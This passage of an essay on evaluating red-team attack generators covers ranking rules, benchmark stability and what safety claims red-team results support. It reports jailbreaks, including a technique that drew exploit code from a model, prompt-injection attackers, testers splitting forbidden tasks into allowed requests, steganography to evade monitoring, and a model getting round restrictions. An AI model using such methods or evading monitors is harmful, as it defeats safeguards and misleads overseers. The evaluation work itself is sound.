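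Choosing the voters is a value judgement, since a test on six versions of Llama and one of Claude gives Llama six votes. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) argue that copies of a task should make a difference, because otherwise the evaluator could not give important tasks more weight.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example in which average ranks violate independence. The example uses AI models and tasks, but it works equally well with three generators, P, Q and R, ranked on nine targets before a fourth generator, S, is added.

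| Number of targets | Order before S | Order with S |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

A generator's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that it wins. Ranking by win rate gives the same order as ranking by average rank when there are no ties. Before S is added, P and Q tie with 10 wins each and R has 7. After S is added, Q leads P by 19 wins to 16, although each target still ranks P and Q in the same order relative to each other. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 wins for P, but their rankings give 16.)

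Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence, because S has no effect on the vote between P and Q. But it can produce a cycle. In this example, P beats Q on six of the nine targets, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five.

The other methods also give something up:

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Average rank or win rate | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Majority vote on each pair | A ranking without cycles |
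| Minimum scores, then one objective | Among generators that qualify, one objective dictates the order |
| Pareto dominance | A complete ranking |
| Weighted sum or product on fixed scales | Reliance on rankings alone, since the sizes of the scores matter |

A weighted sum that rescales to the observed range has the drawbacks of both numerical scores and average ranks, because it depends on the sizes of the scores and on which other generators are present.

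Lanctot and colleagues favour a method called maximal lotteries, which assigns each generator a probability instead of a rank. The method is based on a game in which two players each pick a generator. A player's payoff is the number of targets on which their pick beats the other's, minus the number on which it loses. The maximal lottery is the random choice that no opponent can beat on average. For P, Q and R the probabilities are 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9. Adding S leaves them unchanged and gives S a probability of zero. The method doesn't name a winner when there is a cycle, so it doesn't suit a leaderboard that must name one.

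### Ways out of the theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to procedures that use only rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen argued that a planner who judges how desirable the alternatives are, instead of counting votes, may be justified in using more information than rankings contain. This could include how much each person would gain or lose, if those amounts can be compared between people.

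Success rates can be compared across targets if every target gets the same attack goals and researchers correct for the judge's errors on each one. A gain of 10 percentage points then means one more success in every ten goals on any target. A team can weight each target by how likely it is to matter, and the weighted mean is the probability that an attack works on a target drawn with those weights. Suppose one generator succeeds 60% of the time on a first target and 20% on a second, while another succeeds 45% and 50% of the time. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first generator leads by 48% to 46.5%, and adding a third generator to the comparison can't change the order of these two.

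Zhang and Hardt object that tasks differ in difficulty, so an average gives more credit for progress on an easy task than for progress that took the same effort on a difficult one. This matters if the ranking is meant to reward researchers' effort, but it matters less if a team only wants to know how often the attacks will work.

Topics and fidelity have no common unit, so adding them requires the user to choose how much weight to give each. A developer who wants attacks for safety training could avoid this choice by training copies of a target on each generator's attacks and comparing how often the copies fail against new attacks from other sources. This takes much more work, but it measures something the developer cares about instead of relying on a debatable formula.

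Real rankings may also never form the combinations that cause cycles. With an odd number of voters, majority voting avoids cycles if the alternatives fit along a line on which each voter has one favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues looked for this and two other patterns in HELM, a suite of tests for language models, treating each metric as a voter. Across 57 school and professional subjects, with many small sets of models and metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

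Majority voting always produced a consistent ranking with three accuracy metrics, but did so in 80.8% of cases with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics (time and output length). Red-team objectives are probably closer to the second case, because they measure different things and often conflict. When the researchers searched for failures, they found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others by average rank.

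When majority voting gives no complete ranking, they suggest checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they recommend a shortlist, the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tests. Forty gave a full ranking, 21 more had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models. If success, diversity and fidelity are the voters for Jailbreak-Zero's three configurations, the diversity specialist beats each of the others by two votes to one. The balanced configuration loses both of its comparisons. Majority voting, like average ranks, ignores the sizes of the gaps between it and the others.

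### How stable benchmark rankings are

Zhang and Hardt measured how much irrelevant changes could disturb 18 existing benchmarks. Eleven of these rank models by win rate. In each, they took the top 20% of models and searched the rest for models that would reorder this group when added. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by at least half the number of places possible. This is close to a worst case because an algorithm chose which models to add. Ordinary new models would usually change the order less.

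Benchmarks whose tasks ranked the models more differently had less stable overall rankings. The correlation between task disagreement and instability was 0.61 for the benchmarks based on win rates. It was 0.96 for the seven that average scores, where the irrelevant change was random errors in the tasks' answer keys. Adding varied targets and conflicting objectives would therefore make a red-team leaderboard more informative but probably less stable.

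When one candidate is clearly best, the choice of rule matters little. Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games. No two games produced the same ranking of the programs, but Rainbow came first under all nine rules. Across the rules, only A3C changed position relative to the others, finishing anywhere from second to fifth.

They also tested whether a ranking predicts new results by ranking players on about 28,000 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, and then predicting the finishing order in 3,000 other games. Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each player beats more often than not, made smaller errors than the Elo ratings used in chess. Borda's rule, which awards points for each place, much like averaging ranks, made larger errors than Elo. Researchers could compare rules for ranking red-team generators in the same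 way, by leaving out some targets and checking which rule's ranking best predicts the order of the generators on those targets.

### Whether to publish a single ranking

The best argument for a single ranking is that a team with the budget to run only one generator has to choose, even when each of two candidates beats the other on some measure. Without an agreed rule, developers can each quote the measure on which their own method leads. Lanctot and colleagues add that choosing a rule with known properties makes evaluators state what they value.

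But developers can also exploit a ranking. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to take it to the top of a leaderboard. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks if the leaderboard ranked by mean score and 22 if it ranked by win rate. They assumed that training on a task gives a perfect score on it and changes nothing else, which makes cheating look easier than it is. Developers could similarly raise a red-team generator's mean success rate by specialising it in a few targets where it has the most to gain, while a high win rate would require it to beat its rivals on many targets.

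Win rates are harder to exploit, but adding a new entrant can change how the existing ones rank. In 2025 a new HELM leaderboard used mean scores instead, partly because win rates depend on which other models are present. No rule has every advantage, so the choice depends on whether the organisers worry more about manipulation or about changes in the set of entrants.

A single ranking of red-team generators is worth publishing if it serves a stated purpose and the organisers fix the targets, scales and weights before they see the results. A general leaderboard is much harder to justify, because people who want attacks for different uses would weight the objectives differently. It could still show which generators are dominated, and the range of weights for which each of the others ranks first.

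## Which claims about safety evaluations the evidence supports

A leaderboard ranks generators, but most readers of red-team results want to know about the target, for example whether a model is safe to release. The same results can support a modest claim without supporting a stronger one. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up test in which attack method T succeeds 65% of the time and method C 40%. The claim that T succeeded more often in this test is descriptive, and the figures are enough to establish it. The claim that T would also succeed more often on other requests of the same kind is inferential, and it depends on how the researchers chose the requests and how accurate the judge was. The claim that T is superior is evaluative, and it also depends on whether the success rate is the right thing to compare.

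The table lists common claims, roughly in order of how far they go beyond the recorded results.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Sound wording |
|---|---|---|
| This failure exists | One response, confirmed under a written criterion | "This version gave this response to this input." |
| A found more distinct failures than B | Confirmed failures from both, counted by one rule at equal budgets | "On this target, with this judge and budget, A found 31 kinds of failure and B found 22." |
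| A dominates B | Scores on every named objective, from repeated runs | "A did at least as well as B on all three objectives and better on success." |
| A is the better method | A stated use, and tests on several targets and budgets | "For a team that wants broad coverage, A did better on all five targets." |
| Model X is safer than model Y | The same goals, judge and budget, and attackers that adapt to each model | "These attackers succeeded less often against X than against Y." |
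| The model is robust | No search can establish this | "These testers found no such failure in 300 hours." |
| Users will meet this failure at rate r | A random sample of real use | "The failure occurred in 3 of 10,000 sampled conversations." |

### One confirmed failure

A single failing response is enough to refute a claim that the model never fails in that way, provided people agree on what counts as a failure.

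Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker soon claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards with a prompt, and that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon also found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it applied export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for all users until July 1.

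In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Amazon technique worked but argued that it was not dangerous. Every other model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic proposed judging a jailbreak's severity by four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Proof that a jailbreak exists doesn't show how severe it is on any of these criteria.

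Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in "over 99% of cases", but this figure doesn't show how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

### Claims about generators

A claim that one method found more distinct failures than another describes completed runs. Damianakis and Psounis can say that AutoPI found 31 techniques on AgentDojo and PIMiner found 22, as long as they name the taxonomy they used. The claim that AutoPI generally finds more techniques is also a prediction about future runs, so it needs evidence from repeated runs.

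A claim of dominance is harder to support because it covers every objective. Developers make the same kind of claim about models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often each model responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones:

| Model and setting | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
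| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
| Opus 5, no system prompt | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5, claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5, claude.ai | 99.54% | 0.59% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each do better than the other on at least one measure, so neither dominates. The system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, adds safety instructions, and with it Fable 5.1 dominates Opus 5, meaning it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. It misses dominating Fable 5 by 0.01 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error on either model's score (0.07 or 0.08 points).

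To stop noise from deciding such cases, researchers can state in advance the largest loss they would ignore, such as half a point, and then check whether the confidence interval for the difference rules out a larger one. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because small tests rarely produce one, even when the methods differ.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as "a Pareto improvement" on earlier models in handling harmful requests safely and avoiding needless refusals. The term is reasonable here because the card names both objectives, but the claim applies only to OpenAI's test prompts.

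Researchers who claim that method A is better also have to say what it is better for. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a treatment with a higher survival rate may still have worse side effects or cost too much. Similarly, a generator that dominates another on success and diversity may need ten times the computing power. If A wins on every objective that matters, including computing power, across many targets, few people would object to calling it better. Otherwise, researchers should state the intended use and how much weight they gave each objective.

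### Comparing the safety of two models

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures support a claim about those requests, but the system card makes the broader claim that Astra is "significantly more robust than its predecessors".

A fixed set of attacks can favour newer models. OpenAI built its static jailbreak test from prompts that attacking models had written to break earlier GPT models, so it expected those earlier models to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Including them tests whether Astra had only learned to resist the attacks in its training, but older models are still at a disadvantage.

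OpenAI also tested the models with attackers that adapt to the target's answers over several turns, and Astra again did better than earlier models. This is stronger evidence because these attackers can look for each model's own weaknesses.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, builds its prompt-injection benchmark from attacks submitted to public competitions. Models that competitors targeted tend to score worse on it, so Anthropic reports results only for models that were not in the competitions. *Red Teaming* goes further and argues that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems.

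Even two adaptive attackers can produce different rankings of the same models. Gray Swan trained two versions of its Shade attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios, and it trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version made 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models with reasoning switched on and no special protection against prompt injection.

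| Target | Older Shade | Newer Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 is much more robust than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but less robust against the newer one. Sonnet 5 is the most robust against both, so that result is firmer, at least for these 40 scenarios.

The 56.87% attack success rate reported for Fable 5.1 was measured on a product that combines a classifier and two models. When the classifier detects a request that looks like hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. With the newer attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. The rate is therefore relevant to customers, who use the whole product, but it is poor evidence about Fable 5.1 itself.

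### What a search that finds nothing shows

One successful attack proves that a failure exists. If a search finds none, the failure may still exist, and the search can only put an upper limit on how often attacks of the kind it sampled succeed.

Suppose a generator draws attacks independently from a fixed distribution, and each has probability p of success. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

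(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three approximates the 95% upper bound on the success rate as 3/n when all n attacks fail. With no successes in 300 attacks, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, 300 attacks would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

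A bound of 1% does not rule out success by an attacker who makes many attempts. If the true rate were 0.5%, 300 attacks would all fail 22% of the time, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 attacks without a success.

An upper bound on the attack success rate should be calculated from the number of independent draws, which can be much smaller than the number of attempts. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded with its strongest safeguards on. The upper bound is 0.27% if all 1,100 attempts are counted as independent, and 2.7% if only the 110 scenarios are.

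The results without safeguards suggest that 110 is the better choice. The 29 successful attempts in that test fell in only ten scenarios, while successes spread at random would have reached about 26. Attempts at the same scenario evidently tend to succeed or fail together. Anthropic also selected the scenarios by hand, so neither bound applies to the web pages that users' agents will visit.

Selection is a bigger problem for another result of zero successful attacks in the same system card. In the coding test with the newer Shade, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and no attack on those requests succeeded. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.11% on the attack success rate. But the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the result doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

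On Gray Swan's benchmark, four attacks succeeded in 5,471 trials that Fable 5.1 handled itself, a rate of 0.07%. That rate is consistent with the bound of 0.11%, but the four successes prove that Fable 5.1 has a kind of failure that did not appear in the 2,826 requests.

### Why the bound fails for adaptive search

An adaptive generator's attempts are not independent and have no single probability of success. Suppose a generator picks one of ten strategies at random and spends all 300 attempts refining it. If one strategy works half the time and the other nine never work, nine runs in ten will end without a success. In those runs, the rule of three will put the success rate below 1%, although the true average is 5%.

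Counting whole runs instead of attempts fixes this, but it gives a much looser bound. If 30 independent runs all fail, the upper bound on the chance that another run of the same generator with the same budget would succeed is 9.5%. Anthropic uses eight runs per model of an adaptive attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the target. If all eight runs at a task failed, the upper bound would be 31%.

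Counting runs still bounds the success rate of only the generator that was tested. Let P(x) be the probability that this generator tries attack x, and Q(x) the probability that another attacker does. If Q(x) is never more than c times P(x), then the other attacker's success rate is at most c times the tested generator's. With c = 10, a 1% bound for the tested generator becomes a 10% bound for the other attacker. But if the other attacker uses any attack that the tested generator would never try, no finite c exists, so there is no bound.

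Attack success rates can vary greatly with the attacker used. Against Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched off, the older version of the Shade attacker succeeded in 0.15% of attempts and the newer one in 40.30%. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result for defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Researchers retested twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Once the attackers adapted, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

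### How developers and evaluators word their results

Since an untested attacker could still succeed, a developer can report only that particular testers found no failure. The system card for Fable 5.1 mostly does this. It says that Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" and that the company doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. It also reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours searching and sent over 6,500 requests, and that 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts.

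The statement is sound but narrower than it may seem. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, effective across many tasks and available on a highly capable model. The statement could be true even if many less serious jailbreaks exist.

The number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks. On review, one was permitted work on fixing a vulnerability. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of these sessions ended in a working exploit, but only with the help of a weaker model. The count is therefore zero if a failure requires a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but could reasonably be four if any useful contribution to an exploit counts.

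Launch announcements tend to make bolder claims. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5 as a model "made safe for general use". This evaluative claim specifies no attacker, budget or criterion, and no red-team result could establish it. Three weeks later, in *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

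OpenAI added a similar caution to the Astra card six days after publishing it, noting that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI draws a stronger conclusion from having seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, a practice called steganography. It takes this as an indication that Astra's ability to evade monitoring "may largely be bounded" to tasks needing less reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* lists the claim about steganography among several that the evidence doesn't justify. The criticism is fair, because successful steganography is by definition hard to detect.

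*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an outside evaluation, used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful goals. It concludes that both models "resist the majority of attacks" but that adaptive attacks still get through, while fixed methods of disguising a request hardly work any more. These claims describe the attacks in the study, and separating them by attack type makes them more useful than one overall rate.

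Three judge models rechecked every apparent success in that study, and a majority vote decided whether it counted. If each judge wrongly accepted 5% of failed attacks, independently of the others, the majority would accept only 0.7%. But judges often make the same mistakes, so the improvement is probably smaller. Because only apparent successes were rechecked, any successes the original judge missed stayed uncounted, which would make the reported rates too low.

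Some conclusions depend on a threshold as well as a measurement. In November, Anthropic announced upgraded models in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and judged that they remained below its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but asks what result would have crossed the threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Without a limit fixed in advance, readers can't tell how close 15 days is to the threshold.

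### How often users will meet a failure

The rate at which users meet a failure is

r = Σ w(x) × f(x),

where w(x) is the share of real conversations that contain input x, and f(x) is the probability that the model fails on it. Red teaming can estimate f(x) for the attacks it finds, but it gives no information about w(x). An attack that works half the time adds 0.5 failures per million conversations if one conversation in a million contains it, and 500 if one in a thousand does. The share can also jump when somebody publishes the attack, so even an accurate estimate of r can soon be out of date.

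OpenAI reports error rates on test conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, and warns that these rates are "not representative of average production traffic". For another measure, it replayed more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks in a simulation, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result supports a claim about how the two models compare on work like that of OpenAI's staff, but customers' tasks may differ.

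Anthropic's monitoring found Fable 5.1 getting round restrictions, usually to finish a user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The completions came from internal use and included test transcripts, and the monitor may have missed some cases. The evidence therefore supports the claim that monitoring *detected* the behaviour in fewer than one in 10,000 internal completions.

### Why permissive tests are still useful

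Anthropic says its Shade tests use a "deliberately permissive threat model". The attacker trains on the test scenarios and then gets 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with every attempt. One could object that a success rate of 56.87% under these conditions is weak evidence about safety.

Damianakis and Psounis also give their attacker generous conditions. They say the purpose is to expose the weaknesses that remain once a model resists most standard attacks, and that their figures are neither an estimate of real-world risk nor an upper limit on what other attackers could achieve. A permissive test is therefore not a worst case, as the older Shade's low success rates showed.

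Permissive tests also help developers measure improvements when easier tests no longer can. OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests from its system cards because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. Anthropic uses probes that inspect the results of an agent's actions for hidden instructions. In tests with the newer Shade, the probes cut the success rate of attacks against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%.

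In the same test, at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios with the probes on, compared with 38 without them. The probes would therefore help a great deal against an attacker who gets one or two attempts, but hardly at all against one who gets 200. A developer can act on both figures even though neither predicts how many customers will be attacked.

### A reporting list

A comparison of generators should include the following items. The last column fills them in for Jailbreak-Zero's three configurations where published figures allow.

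| Item | What to report | Jailbreak-Zero's three configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The criterion for success, the goals and their weights, the target's version and safeguards, and the attacker's access | Share of prompts that draw five unsafe answers out of five from Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 14 policies |
| Budget | Attempts per goal, calls to every model, total cost including training, and the stopping rule | 20,000 prompts per policy, with five answers to each |
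| Judge error | The judge's version, prompt and cutoff, with true and false positive rates for each generator from labelled samples | Judge: Llama Guard 3. Each configuration needs its own labelled sample |
| Scores at equal sample size | Coverage and diversity for the same number of successes, beside the totals at equal cost | Topics among up to 1,000 successes per policy |
| Dominance result | Every score for every setting, and which results dominate which | On diversity and fidelity, none of the three dominates another |
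| Reference point | The point, the reason for choosing it, and hypervolume at other plausible points | From (0, 0), the specialists lead by 170.8 to 162.4. From (150, 0.43), the balanced configuration leads by 13.0 to 3.4 |
| Number of runs | Independent runs of the whole procedure, and how much the scores vary between them | One published set of scores each |
| Weight ranges | The weights for which each result ranks first, and the scale | With scores scaled from 0 to 1, the balanced configuration ranks first when diversity has a weight between about 0.31 and 0.80 |

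Wan and colleagues also recommend stating whether success means the model complied or its answer could cause harm. If a generator found nothing, the report should give the number of independent draws or runs and describe the attacks they came from, so readers can calculate the bound and see which attackers it covers.
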